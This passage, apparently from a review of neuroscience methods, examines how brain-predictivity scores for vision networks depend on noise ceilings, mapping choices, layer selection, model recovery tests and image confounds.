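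Maier and colleagues derived the conditions under which common estimates of the ceiling are inaccurate, then checked their formulas on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and on two fMRI datasets and one EEG dataset. If the brain's response to each repeat differs only by independent noise, the split-half method is accurate when there are enough pictures and the noise level stays constant. If the response itself changes, for example because a picture has become familiar, the method counts some of the real response as noise and sets the ceiling too low, so dividing by it inflates the model's score. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of repeats, so it is probably small with 50 repeats, although they did not test recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

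The problem is more serious for films and stories, which each participant usually sees or hears only once. Researchers then have to estimate the ceiling by comparing different people, whose brains respond differently. In their 2021 study of language models, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues predicted each person's responses from those of a group of others, repeated this with larger groups, and extrapolated to an infinitely large one. According to Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, this extrapolation assumes that predictions stop improving sooner than they do, and ignores the extra error that comes from fitting a mapping with more people in it. Both mistakes make the ceiling too low, which may be why studies using this method often report models that score above it. The 2021 finding that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variance relied on this kind of ceiling,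 so the true share may be lower.

Noise that is shared between repeats, such as a slow drift in the equipment, instead raises the estimate of the ceiling because it looks like a real response. When researchers can establish only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound. For a raw correlation of 0.50 and a lower bound of 0.82, the range is 0.50 to 0.61.

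All these methods estimate how well a perfect model could do, but a model can also be judged against how well one brain predicts another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that similarity between brains is typically below the ceiling computed from repeated measurements of one participant. A network could therefore fall well short of a monkey's own ceiling and still predict that monkey as well as a second monkey would.

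### Three models with the same score

Even a perfect ceiling wouldn't help with differences that the mapping removes. Suppose model A has one unit, $a_1$, that is active when a picture contains a face, and another, $a_2$, that is active when it contains a chair. Model B has two units that mix them:

$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

A recorded neuron responds to faces only, with a firing rate of $2a_1$. For four pictures, the numbers are:

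| Picture | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Chair | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Face and chair | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A predicts the neuron perfectly with a weight of 2 on $a_1$ and 0 on $a_2$. Model B also predicts it perfectly, with a weight of $\sqrt2$ on each unit:

$$\sqrt2\,b_1+\sqrt2\,b_2=(a_1+a_2)+(a_1-a_2)=2a_1$$

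Both models get a correlation of 1, though only A has a unit for faces. B's activations are A's activations plotted on rotated axes (the axes are also mirrored, which makes no difference here).

If we define a feature as a direction, B does encode faces, along the direction halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$. But the difference between A and B still affects what the network computes next, because networks usually apply operations to one unit at a time. Suppose the next step replaces negative activations with zero, as many networks do. A's activations don't change. In B, the chair's $b_2$ goes from −0.71 to 0, and now no weighted sum of B's units can reproduce the neuron's responses, so the two layers' scores, which were equal before this step, now differ.

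Silencing a unit would also affect the two models differently. Without $a_1$, model A would lose information about faces but could still detect chairs, while model B without $b_1$ could no longer distinguish a picture containing both objects from one containing neither.

Model C has $a_1$, $a_2$ and a third unit, $a_3$, that is active when a picture has a watermark. The neuron doesn't respond to watermarks, so the mapping gives $a_3$ a weight of 0 and the correlation is still 1. It would still be 1 if C had a thousand more units like this and its output depended entirely on the watermark. Predicting the model's units from the neuron, instead of the other way round, would show that the neuron has no counterpart to $a_3$.

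With real data, extra units can make predictions on new pictures worse, because there are only a few thousand noisy pictures to fit on and an irrelevant unit can match the neuron by chance. Anand and colleagues may have seen this effect when they pruned ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by setting as many as 80% of its weights to zero. Its activations then predicted the recordings with less error. They suggest that pruning removed extraneous information, which made the mapping easier, but they didn't test this explanation.

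### Which differences each regression removes

Ordinary least squares removes the most differences between models. If there are more pictures than units, it makes the same predictions after any rotation of the units or any rescaling of individual units. If $a_1$ becomes ten times smaller, its weight becomes ten times larger.

Ridge regression, another common choice, penalizes large weights by the sum of their squares. Rotation doesn't change this penalty, since model A's weights give $2^2+0^2=4$ and model B's give $(\sqrt2)^2+(\sqrt2)^2=4$. Rescaling does change it, because a unit with smaller activations needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the prediction.

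For example, a neuron might respond as $a_1+a_2$, where the two units are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the model's $a_1$ is then made ten times smaller, least squares still predicts the neuron perfectly. With ridge regression and a penalty of 0.1 (added to the mean squared error), the smaller unit contributes little to the prediction, and the correlation drops to 0.77. PLS with one component does slightly worse, at 0.71, but with two components the correlation returns to 1. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* notes that PLS with all its components is the same as least squares.

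Brain-Score's regression uses 25 components, far fewer than its 1,000 inputs, so rescaling the inputs can change the result, although rotating them does not. The same is true of the principal component step, which keeps whatever varies most. A layer could encode a feature so faintly that this step discards it before the regression. The score therefore depends partly on how strongly a layer encodes a feature relative to everything else in it.

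Some methods can distinguish A from B. Lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, gives A a penalty of 2 and B a penalty of 2.83, so it favours models with a single unit for whatever drives the neuron. Standardising the units to equal variance first can also make the result depend on rotation, because it stretches the activations along the units' axes.

### Comparing geometry and comparing single units

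RSA measures how much the pictures differ from one another within each system, then compares those differences across systems. If we measure the differences as straight-line distances, rotation again has no effect. The face and the chair are 1.41 apart in both A and B.

Many studies use correlation distance instead, which is 1 minus the correlation between the activation patterns for two pictures. *An ecologically motivated image dataset* used it to compare networks with human fMRI. Correlation distance isn't exactly invariant to rotation, because it subtracts each pattern's average over units, and rotation can change that average.

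Unlike regression, RSA is sensitive to the extra unit in model C. In A, the face picture and the face-and-chair picture are 1 apart, the smallest distance between any two pictures that differ. If the second one has a watermark and $a_3$ rises to 3, they are 3.2 apart in C, farther than the face is from the chair. RSA therefore penalises a model for features that the brain area lacks, which is useful for finding out what the model contains. But a poor RSA result could equally mean that the model has the right features in the wrong proportions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

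Fitting weights first, as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did, allows for different proportions but restores some of regression's tolerance. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with fMRI responses to 62 object images, with and without fitting the weights. All nine predicted human IT well after training and fitting, so a good result after both steps is weak evidence for any particular architecture.

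Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares geometry. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables for two systems, with a row for each picture, after subtracting every unit's average. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. Rotating the units or making all of them larger by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so A and B score 1 with each other. Changing one unit's scale does alter it. If all the units are uncorrelated, A and C score about 0.8 when $a_3$ has the same variance as the others, and only 0.16 when $a_3$ varies three times as widely.

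CKA can detect large differences between networks that behave alike. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) altered trained networks step by step, choosing weight changes that barely affected the output. Some altered image classifiers had lower CKA similarity to the original than separately trained networks with other architectures did.

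The same study also shows that CKA can miss a difference in how networks store memories. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to remember the latest input on each of three channels. The original networks stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays constant once the input stops. After a series of random changes, one network had no fixed points left. Its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions while its output stayed stable. Yet by CKA, the altered networks were only about as far from the originals as separately trained networks were.

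To learn whether a model has a *unit* like a given neuron, researchers have to compare them one to one. *CBMM Memo 093*, from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, proposed a one-to-one measure using the same 168 IT sites. A simple version correlates the neuron with every unit and keeps the best match. In the four-picture example, A scores 1 because $a_1$ matches the neuron perfectly, while neither unit in B correlates above 0.71. Rescaling a unit or adding $a_3$ doesn't change this result.

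When each neuron is matched only to its best unit, several neurons can share the same unit while other units go unmatched. Strict one-to-one matching prevents this but needs equal numbers of units and neurons. Soft matching removes that requirement by giving each unit a fixed weight that can be split among several neurons, then choosing the split with the best overall fit. Every unit must be matched, so C's watermark unit now lowers C's score.

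One-to-one comparisons may be too strict for these recordings. Many of the sites record the combined activity of several neurons, so even a perfect copy of IT might have no single unit that matches a site.

| Measure | Rotating the units (A and B) | Rescaling one unit | Adding a unit the neuron ignores (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | No effect | No effect | No effect with enough data |
| Ridge, or PLS with few components | No effect | Can change the score | No effect with enough data |
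| RSA with straight-line distances | No effect | Can change the score | Can change the score |
| CKA | No effect | Can change the score | Can change the score |
| Best single unit, by correlation | Can change the score | No effect | No effect with enough data |
| Soft matching, by correlation | Can change the score | No effect | Can change the score |

### One layer for the whole model

Each of these measures compares one set of activations with the brain, so researchers must choose a layer. Linsley and colleagues fitted every layer and reported the best result. Kubilius and colleagues did the same for most networks, but they assigned the four parts of their own network, CORnet-S, to V1, V2, V4 and IT in advance. They still chose its best time point. The person who submits a model to the platform selects the layer for each brain area, according to BERG's *brainscore vision*, the documentation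 for a tool that predicts brain responses using the platform's models.

Picking the best layer favours networks with many layers, because some layers will score well by luck. If 50 layers all had a true score of 0.50, with independent errors of about 0.01, the best would score about 0.52. The real advantage is probably smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it may still affect rankings, since leading models often differ by only a few hundredths. In Schrimpf and colleagues' first ranking, the strongest image classifiers had overall scores between about 0.52 and 0.56. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of pictures and scoring it on another.

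A model's IT score therefore describes a single layer. The rest of the network could change completely without affecting the score, as long as that layer's activations stayed the same and no other layer scored higher.

### How much do rankings depend on the measure?

*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 alignment measures using 80 vision models that had results on all of them. The average correlation between two measures was only 0.198, and some correlations were negative. The measures used different recordings, pictures and tasks as well as different formulas, so the low average doesn't show how much the formula alone matters. Measures for the same brain area, such as IT, agreed better with one another than with the rest.

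Brain-Score's overall ranking also depended heavily on how it combined its results. The overall score was the plain average of a neural score and a behavioural score. The behavioural scores were more spread out, so they accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for the neural scores. The two best models overall ranked 71st and 75th on neural predictivity. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks across all measures instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the original. A high overall rank therefore reflected a model's behaviour much more than its internal representations.

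Anand and colleagues changed the mapping while using the same kind of recordings. They trained a small neural network to predict responses at V4 and IT sites from a model's activations. For ResNet-50, the average error was 0.379 with a linear mapping and 0.265 with the neural network. With the more flexible mapping, AlexNet had the lowest error of the eight models they tested, beating DenseNet-169, which Schrimpf and colleagues had named among the three most brain-like networks in 2018. The two rankings aren't directly comparable, because the 2018 ranking included behaviour, while Anand and colleagues measured error size instead of correlation and let the mapping draw on several layers at once. Still, which network counts as more brain-like can depend on how the score is computed.

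When measures disagree, researchers need test cases with known answers to tell which measure is right. They can also apply a stricter test to models that tie. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes that a model should count as aligned with a brain region only if it also matches that region's pattern of alignment with other regions. A layer that predicts IT well would have to resemble V4, V1 and other regions to the same degree that IT does. This test could distinguish two models that reach the same IT score with different features. It wouldn't distinguish A from B if researchers measured the pattern with least squares, because they would get the same score for every region.

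## Can the score pick out the right model when the right answer is known?

A model recovery test checks whether a benchmark ranks the right model first when the right answer is known. Researchers can't run this check on IT cortex because no one knows exactly how it works, so they use an artificial network whose design they know. They treat the network's activations as recordings and score several candidate models against them. If the benchmark works, the candidate with the same design as that network should score highest.

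The test also matters for learning about a model from brain data. If a different kind of network predicts the hidden network as well as its twin does, we can't conclude from a high score that the predictor has the features that distinguish the hidden network.

### A network in place of the brain

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran this test with six image classifiers. AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S are convolutional, and CORnet-S also has recurrent connections. ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, cuts a picture into patches and combines information from them with an operation called attention. MLP-Mixer-B/16 also works on patches, but combines them with ordinary weighted sums.

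Han and colleagues used each of six networks in turn as the target, in place of a brain, and compared all six with it. The candidate that shared the target's design had been trained from different random starting weights, so it was more like a second animal of the same species than a copy. The exception was MLP-Mixer, which had identical weights in both roles. The researchers used 3,200 pictures of the kind in Brain-Score's IT benchmark and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They predicted each unit's responses with ridge regression and scored each candidate by the median correlation for its best layer.

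This test was much easier than a real experiment because the right design was always among the candidates and the activations contained no noise. The researchers estimated that matching the coverage of real brain recordings would mean sampling between 1 and 200 units per layer.

The right design won for most target layers, but in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S a different design scored higher. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, which would wrongly suggest that the hidden network had recurrent connections. In other layers, the right design's lead over a wrong one was not statistically significant. Neuroscientists have used the same reasoning on real brains. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study that argued for recurrence in the primate visual pathway partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better.

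CKA was more reliable and always ranked the right design first. Some wrong designs scored almost as high when the researchers sampled 3,000 of the target's units, but the right one had a clear lead when they used all of them. In an earlier version of the study (2022), which had five candidates, CKA began to give wrong results in some layers when it used only 1% of the target's units.

The choice of pictures also affected the result. Han and colleagues measured how well a set of pictures separated the right design from the others with an index:

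$$\text{identifiability}=\frac{s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}}+\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the right design's score and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher index values than textures and noise, even for the early layers that supposedly correspond to V1 and V2. Brain-Score used the textures and noise for those two areas. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each of the other two kinds, but it suggests that some benchmarks use pictures that don't distinguish well between models.

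A neuroscientist's candidate models are unlikely to include the brain's exact design, so Han and colleagues also left out the exact match and asked an easier question: whether 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers would score differently on a target from one of the two families. The table shows the number of target layers for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | Layers | No clear difference, regression | No clear difference, CKA |
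|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 1 | 7 |

In the remaining layers, the family averages differed, but individual networks varied so much that a researcher with only a few from each family could easily pick the wrong family.

In these cases the score fails to identify the architecture, but it may still compare representations correctly. Two architectures trained on the same photographs may learn similar features, in which case they should get similar scores. CORnet-S could be the best match for those ResNet18 layers, but it would be a mistake to infer their architecture from that match.

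### Millions of simulated choices

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports a test with realistic noise and examines how fitting changes the representations. The test used simulated human behaviour because realistic noise is easier to simulate for single choices than for a whole population of neurons.

Their starting point was a dataset of 4.7 million human responses. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out, from a set of 1,854 photographs of objects. A network can make the same choice if we calculate how similar it finds each pair and pick the photograph outside the most similar pair. Avitan and Golan took the activations $X$ from each network's final representational layer, with one row per photograph, and calculated the similarities as

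$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

where $W$ is a linear transformation fitted to the choices. A layer with $p$ units needs $p\times p$ weights, so the fit can mix every unit with every other.

They fitted $W$ for each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million of the human choices, creating 20 artificial participants as humanlike as this method could make them. They added enough randomness to match real people, whose answers agree with the majority of other people's 67.8% of the time. Each artificial participant then produced new choices, and they tested how well each of the 20 networks predicted them, fitting $W$ again from scratch. Recovery succeeded when the network that had produced the choices also best predicted new ones. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

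With a few thousand choices for fitting, the score picked out the right model in less than 20% of simulations. The success rate was still below 50% with 100,000 choices, which Avitan and Golan describe as a typical small experiment, and below 80% with 4.2 million. Adding ten more networks lowered the rate with 4.2 million choices to about 70%.

The score did not do much better on broader questions. The top-scoring network had the right type of training objective (with labels, without labels, or matching pictures to text) in 73.7% of cases and belonged to the right family (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%. If the two families were equally common, random guessing would pick the right one half the time.

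A network could lose on choices it had produced itself, probably partly because of how much fitting it needed. The method penalises a $W$ that changes the network's original pattern of similarities. A network that was very unlike people at first needed a large change to become an artificial participant, and the later fit had to recover that change from limited data. A network that resembled people from the start had less to learn. Consistent with this, Avitan and Golan found that networks that had changed more during the first fit were harder to recover. The number of dimensions in the transformed features also had an effect, but giving every network 500 inputs, and so the same number of weights, did not help.

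The mistakes were systematic. A version of ResNet-50 from CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching pictures with text, often scored highest at predicting choices that other networks had produced. It was also one of the best predictors of real people's choices, so its success with people may partly reflect a general advantage under this kind of fitting.

A less flexible $W$ made the right network easier to recover but predictions less accurate. With the full $W$, several networks came close to the noise limit on the real human choices, and none scored significantly higher than the rest. Choosing the mapping that gives the highest scores therefore tends to hide the differences between networks.

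We can't apply these percentages directly to neural recordings, because each picture produces many continuous measurements from a brain, while each trial here produced a single choice among three. Avitan and Golan say it is still unknown how bad the problem is for neural data. They also point out that in a real experiment the true model, the brain, is never among the candidates, so passing a recovery test is only a minimum requirement.

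### Real brains give very different models similar scores

When Han and colleagues used Brain-Score to score 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on real monkey recordings, the scores varied little across networks in V2, V4 and IT, with standard deviations of 0.021, 0.023 and 0.016. V1 was an exception. The three best models there were VOneNets, which have known properties of V1 built in. So the score can detect a difference in features, at least when researchers add features that the brain area is known to have.

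AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The comparison is rough, because the brain recordings are noisy and the network's activations are not. But it suggests that a model could have the brain's features and still get a middling score, since AlexNet got a similar score when predicting a network with the same design and training.

Studies of human fMRI have found the same lack of variation on a larger scale. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell et al., 2021) compared 72 networks with 16 regions of the human visual system. Large differences in architecture had very little effect on the scores, but the training task had a clear one. Networks trained to classify objects or trained without labels scored relatively well. Reweighting a network's features substantially improved its predictions, and the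 improvement persisted on thousands of new images.

The group's later study, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), moved the emphasis from the task to the training pictures. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the study found that very different architectures reached similar scores, and that the most consistent influence was the variety of a network's "visual diet", the pictures it had learned from. Avitan and Golan cite the same study as a case where flexible comparison could not distinguish qualitatively different networks.

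*Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. The best group overall was V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained on unlabelled video, but two versions of CLIP and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes did comparably well. The 26 lowest-scoring networks were all based on ResNet-50 and trained on the same four million pictures of indoor scenes, each for a different task. Their low scores fit the idea that training on a narrow range of images lowers a network's score, although their tasks also differed from those of the other networks.

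If this is right, a high score is evidence about the pictures a network learned from, and much weaker evidence about how it processes them. Networks with similar scores can still differ, though. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that used networks to generate pictures meant to drive neurons to particular responses. Networks that accurately predicted responses to natural images varied greatly in how well their pictures worked, so they must have differed in ways that affected the neurons but did not show in their prediction scores.

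### A high score that missed the circuit's properties

Similar scores for different models are more worrying because the top-scoring models do not always have the known properties of the brain area. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case where the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit.

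The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the entorhinal cortex, which helps animals keep track of where they are. It contains neurons called grid cells, each of which fires at many places spaced in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Some researchers had reported that networks develop similar units when trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, found that networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like units. The units appeared only when researchers chose and tuned the training targets in a way that produced them, and even then they lacked key properties of real grid cells. Yet *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* reports that models of the rodent entorhinal cortex predict its neurons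 almost as well as recordings from other animals do.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that neuroscientists, lacking an agreed definition of a good model, adopted neural predictivity as a proxy and then chose models that maximised it. They call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In their view, linear regression favours networks with certain general properties, so researchers who select for high scores are rediscovering what regression favours instead of learning about the brain.

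*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* defends the method by arguing that scores should have kept rising if researchers had simply been exploiting the measure, but they have levelled off or fallen. It attributes the large improvements to real advances in AI, such as the first networks trained on ImageNet. Measures that involve no fitting have often favoured the same types of model as regression, including in the entorhinal cortex. The paper also reports that models made only of grid cells predict recordings from that region poorly, because its neurons are so varied.

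The first reply is weaker than it looks. The selection that Schaeffer and colleagues object to could have happened early, and scores could then have levelled off because the approach had reached its limit. Agreement between several measures is better evidence, but the measures can share a bias.

The point about varied neurons is the strongest, and it helps explain how both sides can be right. Benchmarks usually report the median neuron's score, so a model can score well in an area where most neurons aren't regular grid cells and still get the grid cells wrong. It could be the best available model of the area's overall activity, but someone who concluded from its high score that it contained grid cells, which the area is best known for, could easily be wrong.

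### Using a second brain as the standard

The NeuroAI Turing Test sets a pass mark for models instead of ranking them. A model passes if it differs from the brains no more than they differ from one another, and if its behaviour also matches. The test is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

For the internal part of the test, researchers choose a measure $M$ and calculate two sets of distances:

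$$\Delta_{\text{brains}}=\{M(X_i,X_j): i\neq j\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}=\{M(X_m,X_i)\}$$

where $X_i$ and $X_j$ are recordings from two individuals and $X_m$ is the model's activations. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and a summary such as the median doesn't show the model to be systematically further away.

By this measure, models are close to the limit on the standard monkey IT recordings, where they reach about 90% of the consistency between animals. The proposal concludes that researchers should move to new recordings instead of chasing small gains on these. In the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, however, even the best models fall far short of the consistency between animals.

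Those IT recordings also pose a practical problem because they come from only two monkeys. Regression gives two brain-to-brain scores, one in each direction, and two scores for the model. Four values can be split into two pairs in six ways, so even if both model scores were below both brain-to-brain scores, a rank test would give a 1 in 6 probability of this happening by chance. That is well above the usual threshold of 1 in 20, so the first half of the test can never fail a model on two animals, and the result depends entirely on comparing the medians.

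*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* discusses the worry that the test is too lenient. Recording too few neurons or showing too few pictures makes two brains look less alike than they are, which lowers the standard a model must meet. The paper suggests collecting more data and checking whether the consistency between brains keeps improving. A model may also beat a second brain because it resembles an average of many brains more closely than any individual brain does.

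More data would not solve the problem that Han and colleagues found. Suppose two ResNet18s with different random starts stand in for two animals. In the layers where CORnet-S scored higher than the second ResNet18, regression would not distinguish it from a ResNet18, even with thousands of units and no noise. Passing this test therefore shows that a model is as close as another individual *under the chosen measure*, and a lenient measure makes passing easy. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found the same problem with real data. Its best networks matched or beat brain-to-brain predictions in almost every region under linear regression, but showed no similar sign of reaching the limit under RSA.

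The proposal leaves the choice of measure to the researcher, but recommends the strictest one that suits the question. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the strictest set of mappings that can still accurately turn one animal's responses into another's, then allowing a model only those. The mappings must work in both directions, and predicting the model from the brain would catch extra features such as the watermark unit in the earlier example. However, how strict the mapping can be depends on how much the animals differ. If two animals' neurons encode the same information in different mixtures, the mapping has to allow for that, and will then miss the same difference between a model and a brain.

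### Comparing whole patterns of alignment

*Only Brains Align with Brains* also uses a second brain for comparison and adds the test of cross-region patterns described earlier. For example, one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, nearby regions less well, and distant regions even less well.

Here is an example with invented scores, as a fraction of what a second brain achieves:

| Predictor | V1 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
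|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
| Layer P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Layer Q | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The two layers would score the same on a V1 benchmark. But layer Q predicts everything roughly equally well, so it must contain much information that V1 does not.

The study compared patterns across 19 visual regions. The patterns were highly consistent from person to person but differed between regions. No network matched the brain's patterns as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA models had the best ordinary scores but matched the patterns poorly in most regions. Under linear regression, they behaved rather like layer Q, predicting V1 and higher areas to a similar degree. When the researchers required a network to be among the best on both the score and the pattern, far fewer networks qualified for most regions.

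This is better than a single score for learning what a model contains, because it can reveal features that the model has but the target region lacks. With regression, it can reveal them only if some other recorded region responds to them.

It's less clear why every network fell short. The brain patterns come from fMRI, which blurs signals between neighbouring pieces of cortex, so adjacent regions may look more alike than their neurons are. Two people's scans would share this blurring, which a network lacks. The researchers compared the patterns with the density of anatomical connections between regions in 1,065 people, and found above-chance similarity in six of the 19 regions. This is some evidence that the patterns reflect something real about the brain, but anatomical connections may also be densest between neighbours, so blurring could produce a similar pattern.

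Neither the consistency between people nor the anatomical check shows that comparing patterns would pick out the right model. Researchers could test this with Han and colleagues' method by treating the layers of a hidden network as brain regions, then checking whether its twin reproduces the pattern of alignment better than networks of other designs do.

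## What besides shared features can produce a high score?

A network can predict a neuron's responses without encoding the feature that drives them, if it encodes another feature that correlates with that one across the test pictures. Suppose a neuron in IT responds to anything shaped like a cat, whatever its surface, and a unit in a network responds to fur, whatever its shape. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things usually have fur. If half the pictures contain a cat shape, half contain fur, and the two are either both present or both absent in 90% of pictures, the unit and the neuron have a correlation of 0.8. The fur unit then accounts for 64% of the neuron's variance, which is more than the best networks account for in real IT recordings.

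Fur is a confound here, meaning that it varies with the property we care about, so we can mistake one for the other. We wouldn't discover the mistake by testing the mapping on new pictures, because fur and cat shapes occur together in those too. An experimenter would have to include pictures of hairless cats and fur coats. If fur were equally common with and without cat shapes, the two would be uncorrelated.

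### The argument over benchmarks

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that confounds between image features could explain much of the networks' success at predicting neural responses. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many image classifiers rely more on texture. A classifier's texture features could predict neurons that respond to shape, giving the network a high score even though its features differ from the brain's.

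The usual benchmarks can't rule out that something besides shared features produced a high score. Brain-Score combines results from pictures of objects in many sizes, positions and poses into one number, so the score doesn't show which properties the network and the neurons handle alike. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one property at a time to test whether the model and the brain respond in the same way.

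Dujmović and colleagues ran simulations with a confound they had added deliberately. They took pictures from the monkey IT recordings, added a small patch of pixels whose location depended on the object's category, and trained a network to classify them. Networks trained on such pictures tend to use the patch and ignore the object. By moving the patches, the team could raise or lower the network's RSA match with IT, and with some placements the network matched IT as well as networks pretrained on ordinary photographs did. In unpublished tests with Brain-Score's regression, adding patches raised the score sharply wherever the patches were placed. This fits with how regression works, since a patch indicates the category, IT responses depend partly on category, and a linear mapping can give each patch whatever weight best predicts those responses.

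Nobody adds patches to real benchmark pictures, so these simulations show only that a confound *can* produce a high score.

The journal published the paper with many commentaries. In one, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false dichotomy, since both test a model's predictions. A controlled experiment addresses a precise question, but its design depends on the experimenter's theory and may leave out what makes natural scenes hard. They also point out that a network that accepts any picture is unusually easy to test. For instance, researchers can generate pictures on which two networks disagree and see which network people agree with. The discovery that networks rely on texture has already led to training methods that make them rely more on larger-scale structure.

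DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues complain in *Let's move forward* (2023) that the critics offer no better model. The group includes several of Brain-Score's creators and favours adding more tests to the platform. DiCarlo and colleagues also argue that hypotheses based on specially made stimuli often cover "a near-zero fraction of image space", and that any pattern of behavioural results could become a benchmark.

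Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) argue in *For human-like models, train on human-like tasks* that models differ from humans because of the tasks they are trained on. Texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but anyone who wants to sit on a chair needs to know its shape and position. Hermann and colleagues expect existing types of network to become more human-like if researchers train them to move around and handle objects.

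These are good reasons to keep using networks as models of vision, which Bowers and colleagues say they never opposed, but they do little to solve the problem of confounds. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their response to the commentaries, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues write that they were surprised how few of the commentators mention it. Golan and colleagues do, and they concede that benchmarks with many natural pictures risk inconclusive results because they weren't designed to distinguish between mechanisms. A neuroscientist can accept that risk in exchange for broad coverage, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants to know whether a layer encodes fur or cats.

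### Predicting neurons from the background

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) looked for a confound in the real IT benchmark. Most of its pictures show objects in random poses, but some show an object in a standard pose on several backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted Brain-Score's regression on all the random-pose pictures and half the standard-pose ones, then made 168 pairs from the other half.

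In the control condition, the network received the same picture as the monkey. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background, and the mapping still had to predict the neurons' response to the picture the monkey saw. The share of variance explained fell by more than half for all four networks tested.

Researchers use this benchmark to measure object recognition, but a large part of the score does not come from the object. Malhotra and Bowers warn that the rest may not measure object recognition either. The two pictures in a swapped pair share the object's texture as well as its shape, so a texture detector could still score well.

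The result is weaker evidence that the network and IT have different features. The monkey saw the background too, and IT neurons may respond to it. For instance, the face-selective neurons that Linsley and colleagues mapped responded partly to the surroundings that go with faces. A network that encoded backgrounds exactly as IT does would also do badly in the swap condition. The test pictures may also exaggerate the effect. They all show standard poses, so the objects vary less and the backgrounds account for more of the difference between pictures than in the full benchmark.

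### Pictures unlike those used for fitting

Another way to look for confounds is to fit the mapping on one kind of picture and test it on another in which different properties are correlated. Ren and Bashivan did this for 38 networks in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* (2024), using recordings from V4 in three macaques. One set of pictures showed objects on random backgrounds, and the other showed abstract patterns, generated by an optimisation procedure, that didn't resemble any nameable object.

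They fitted the mapping on half the object pictures, then tested it on the other half and on the patterns. With ResNet-50, the correlation for new object pictures was above 0.6 at 85% of the recording sites and never below 0.4. For the patterns, it was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%. The network had predicted responses to object pictures well at most of the sites where it did poorly on the patterns.

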